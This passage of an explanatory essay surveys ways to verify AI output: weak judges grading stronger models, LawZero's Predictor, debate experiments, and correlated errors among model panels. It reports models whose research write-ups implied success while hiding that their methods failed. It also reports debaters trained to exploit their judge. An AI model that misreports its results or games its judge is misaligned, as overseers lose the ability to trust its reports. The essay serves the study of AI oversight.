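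In the other study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, but both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say the write-ups' descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue, but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A verifier that checks one sentence at a time could pass most of such a write-up.

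In both studies, the judges had an advantage over the agents. The authors had spent months on their questions, and Epoch AI had the human method for comparison. Nobody has that advantage when a model works on a question that no person has answered.

### How a weaker judge misgrades a stronger model

Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the model it is judging is right on those 70 and 20 more.

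| Questions | Judge's own answer | Model's answer | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | Right | Correct |
| 20 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | Wrong | The same wrong answer | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | A different wrong answer | Wrong |

The model's true score is 90%, but the judge gives it 76%. If these verdicts were used as rewards, training would penalize the 20 correct answers that the judge marks wrong and reward the six mistakes that the model and the judge share.

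Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they used leading models' answers to grade other models on a multiple-choice test. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones. The six shared mistakes in the example also reflect their data. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

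A judge may do better if it checks the reasons for an answer, since checking is often easier than answering. Researchers have proposed helping the judge by training a separate model to predict what is true, by having two models argue in front of it, or by asking several models and accepting the answer they agree on.

### A separate predictor of truth

The nonprofit LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI around a component called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 5% for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". An ordinary language model instead calculates how likely words are to come next, so it can give a high probability to a falsehood that people often repeat.

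In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how software would sort the Predictor's training material into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become factual records. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, one record is that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the society did say this, even though the claim is false.

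The Predictor then has to explain the records. For a record that an author wrote X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. Others might be that the author made a mistake or copied one. A component called the Explainer proposes the explanations, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. The aim is to approximate the probability that follows from combining a starting estimate with all the records. For a single claim, the rule is:

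odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The arsenic claim shows how this works, with invented numbers. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a report in a leading journal is six times as likely when such a claim is true, the odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Two later studies contradict the claim. If each result is five times as likely when the claim is false, the odds fall to 6 to 225, a probability of 2.6%. But if the second study merely repeats the first one's flaws, it adds almost no evidence, and the probability is about 12%. The Predictor therefore has to work out which sources depend on one another rather than just count them.

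The training signal depends only on how well the Predictor's probabilities fit a fixed set of records. Developers must not use what happens after a Predictor gives an answer to reward it or to choose between two versions, though they can add those outcomes to the data for a new Predictor. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts a loss and then makes the prediction accurate by playing badly. A Predictor rewarded for forecasting events it could influence might similarly learn to make its forecasts come true. Persuading or pleasing a judge also benefits a policy trained on a verifier's verdicts, but not the Predictor.

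Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the risk of certain harms, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might estimate a 55% chance that they would, but the system would withhold that estimate from the user.

### What the safety result assumes

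Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm despite this safeguard:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, when the Predictor is still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

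The result depends on C and R being small, which is supported by argument rather than measurement. The argument for a small R is that causing a difficult harm would take many coordinated errors, which a random Predictor would very rarely make. The argument for a small C is that the training signal never favors harm. But training could favor dangerous Predictors by accident, if the features that help a Predictor fit the data also tend to make it dangerous. The proof assumes that this effect is limited.

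A more important limit for an arbiter is that the result concerns harm, not accuracy. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. A Predictor could be safe in this sense and still be wrong about arsenic in 2010, for the same reasons scientists were. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that the Predictor becomes accurate as data and computing grow without limit, but this does not establish how accurate a Predictor of a particular size would be.

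Their paper is theoretical. It lists what the sorting of records must achieve but provides no finished algorithm, and LawZero says some of the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model with their method and checking whether its reasoning becomes safer and more accurate. The results would be only indirect evidence about the Predictor, which they intend to train from scratch. To test the Predictor as an arbiter, developers could have it forecast the results of replications that finish after its training data ends, and compare its Brier score with those of human forecasters.

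One objection is that the Predictor might come to treat "X is true" as meaning "people believe X". In most fields, its data would contain few factual records and many records of what people wrote. Older medical textbooks that blamed ulcers on stress are equally consistent with stress causing ulcers and with doctors merely believing it did. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many scattered statements more simply than a separate reason for each, and that measurements and proofs help fix what "true" means. They treat this as a premise that still needs testing. It is most plausible where measurements are plentiful, because elsewhere a belief that spread from one textbook to another explains the statements just as simply.

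Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a Predictor may have internal knowledge it can't express in words. Its explanations could then leave out the real basis for a verdict.

### Who decides what enters as fact

Applying the rule for sorting records takes judgment. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact. Both are true, but neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof, so somebody had to decide that the evidence was strong enough. Bengio and colleagues say that the designers may give some scientific statements factual status.

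That decision matters because the mathematics assumes that every factual record is true. A statement recorded as fact gets a probability of 100%, and no later evidence can lower it. If the designers had recorded the arsenic finding as fact in 2010, the studies of 2012 could not have changed the Predictor's estimate without the designers removing the record and retraining it. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind and recommend checks on data quality.

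A stricter rule would record only that an instrument gave a certain reading for a certain sample, which remains true even if the sample was contaminated. But most readings reach a database through someone's report, and that person may have invented them. Recording only that a laboratory reported the reading would be safer still, because the Predictor could then doubt whether the report was accurate. If the designers treated every measurement this way, though, few facts would be left to define "true".

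### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. The method requires no list of established facts. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a false argument would lose because a capable opponent could point out its flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, often one assigned by the researchers.

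The experiments published in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. In some, the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see, and debate helped judges more than consultancy did. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges who heard only a consultant often went wrong because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. But when Kenton and colleagues gave debaters no hidden information in 2024, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own. So part of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters showing the judge the right parts of the passage, which they could not do for a new scientific question because no passage contains the answer.

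In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each claim, the judge first chose between a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one statement in three short turns, and the judge chose again. The debaters had no secret information.

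| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The human judges became more accurate after the debate, while it is not yet known whether the SciFy experts who changed their minds did. But the judges' accuracy after the debate was still low, at 57.6%, when guessing would get 50% right. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate. With so few judges, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so they may have done no better than guessing. There is therefore stronger evidence that debate helped than that it made people good judges.

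Debate had mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that could be chance, and in most settings debate brought no gain comparable to the gain for human judges. These two models already knew most of the answers, so their results are weak evidence about judges that know far less than the debaters. When groups of judges running on the same model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In groups that mixed different models, the reverse was true.

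In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate improves a weaker AI judge's verdicts for use as rewards. One model solved a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of it critiqued the solution and could agree or disagree. A program checked whether the solution was right. The last column shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 compared with when the judge saw only the first model's defense.

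| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

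The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but only one of them benefited. According to Elasky and colleagues, for a pair to benefit, the critic has to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge has to check the critic's objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

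Where debate worked, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate about the same. This is useful for a reward signal because false acceptances do more damage in training than false rejections. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so developers could skip the later rounds to save compute.

But a developer can tell whether the critic is better than the judge only by testing both on solutions whose correctness is known. For questions beyond human knowledge, the developer has to assume that the result from easier questions still holds, and there is some reason to doubt that. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues with four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method worked less well as the gap in capability between the judge and the judged system grew. A dishonest debater could also make an argument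 too complicated for the judge to follow, even if an opponent objects.

Training the debaters creates a further risk because they are rewarded for convincing the judge. Carro and colleagues describe one experiment in which this training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge, and another in which it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

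### Agreement among models

Asking several models and accepting what they agree on is simpler than debate, but shared mistakes limit it, as they do a panel of graders. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, the share that both accept is 1% when ρ is 0 and 3.7% when ρ is 0.3.

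That difference matters a great deal when most claims are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are true and each model accepts 90% of the true ones, with the same correlation between its mistakes on true claims:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that both accept | 81 | 84 |
| False claims that both accept | 9 | 33 |
| Share of jointly accepted claims that are false | 10% | 28% |

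Models probably share errors because they learn from much of the same text. A mistake repeated across textbooks, news reports and websites reaches models from every company. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same design or a similar size, made more similar mistakes. After accounting for these factors, more accurate models still had more similar errors. The analysis did not include training data, so it doesn't prove that shared data is the cause, but it does suggest that using more accurate models will not make a panel more independent.

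Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also used probes, which are simple programs that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With probes, two models both accepted 9% of false claims, compared with 13% with written answers. The rate was lower because the probes were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

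Choosing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps explain why, since correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. A less accurate model from another company may therefore be a worse second judge than a more accurate one from the same company.

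Adding more judges soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses this formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 9 judges and the measured average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a claim against a text. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of nine independent judges of the same ability.

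A majority can also outvote the one model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. If a new model were far more capable than the others, the vote would mark its correct answers wrong on the questions the others missed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently giving the same wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. That test had only 46 questions, so it can't show how common the problem is.

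Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so if two models accept both, they share an error. In the comparison where up to 37% of the claims accepted by both models were false, this check alone proved that at least 11% were false.

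The check misses consistent errors. If both models accept that 61 is more than 72 and reject that it is less, their answers are as consistent as correct ones. A model trained to avoid contradictions makes mostly errors of this kind, so the check is least useful for the models that seem most reliable. The check also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" are not such a pair, because the drug might have no effect.

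Disagreement between two models is more informative than agreement. If they disagree about a claim, at least one of them must be wrong and someone should look for more evidence, whereas models that agree may both be repeating the same mistake.

### Contested science

When scientists disagree about a claim, an arbiter could report what most experts believe, what the evidence is, or its own estimate of the probability that the claim is true. These reports would have differed in the early 1980s on whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most doctors believed they didn't, but the evidence included new papers linking a bacterium to the disease. A good forecaster might have given the idea a reasonable probability without treating it as settled.

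The expert consensus is the easiest to verify, because anyone can survey the experts. But a model rewarded for matching the consensus isn't rewarded for correcting it. A summary of the evidence lets readers check the sources themselves, though the arbiter can still mislead them by its choice of studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a format in which two models argue over whether a claim is true, citing sources, and the judge writes down the reasons for the final verdict. Someone who disagrees can then challenge a particular reason as well as a particular source.

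Only the arbiter's own probability can improve on what experts already think, but it is also the hardest to check. Checking it requires many claims that were eventually settled, and those may have been easier to judge than the ones still in dispute. An arbiter's record on settled claims could therefore make it look more reliable than it is on open ones. It is safest to report all three separately and to reward the probability only when later evidence settles the claim.

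Some disputes also involve values. "This food additive is safe" combines a factual claim about the size of a risk with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. An arbiter can estimate the risk, but more data won't settle whether it is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues would record "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said. This lets the Predictor learn from moral statements without its designers having to decide whether such statements can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the Predictor will discover moral truths, and their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite answer.

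*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, was the first full proposal for public standards of AI truthfulness. They suggested that AI systems should avoid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release. A system could still discuss an open question if it stated its uncertainty. But someone has to decide what the system should have known, and Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could take over the evaluation and use it for censorship or propaganda.

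The danger would be greater if many developers used one body's verdicts as training rewards. A mistaken verdict would then appear in all their models, and agreement among those models would seem to confirm it. The mistake could also be hard to correct. If funders relied on that body, they might refuse to pay for the experiment that would prove it wrong, and new papers might cite its verdict as evidence. LawZero's ban on rewarding the effects of answers does not remove this risk, because those papers could enter the training data of the next Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberately slanted data from their safety result.

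Separate arbiters would help only if they used different evidence and methods, since models trained on the same records would largely share their errors. They should also publish their sources and allow appeals, so that a scientist with new data can get a verdict changed. Even careful reviewers can disagree, as FutureHouse and Scale AI did over the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam. If only one of them had checked, the public would have seen a single figure and not known that it was open to dispute.
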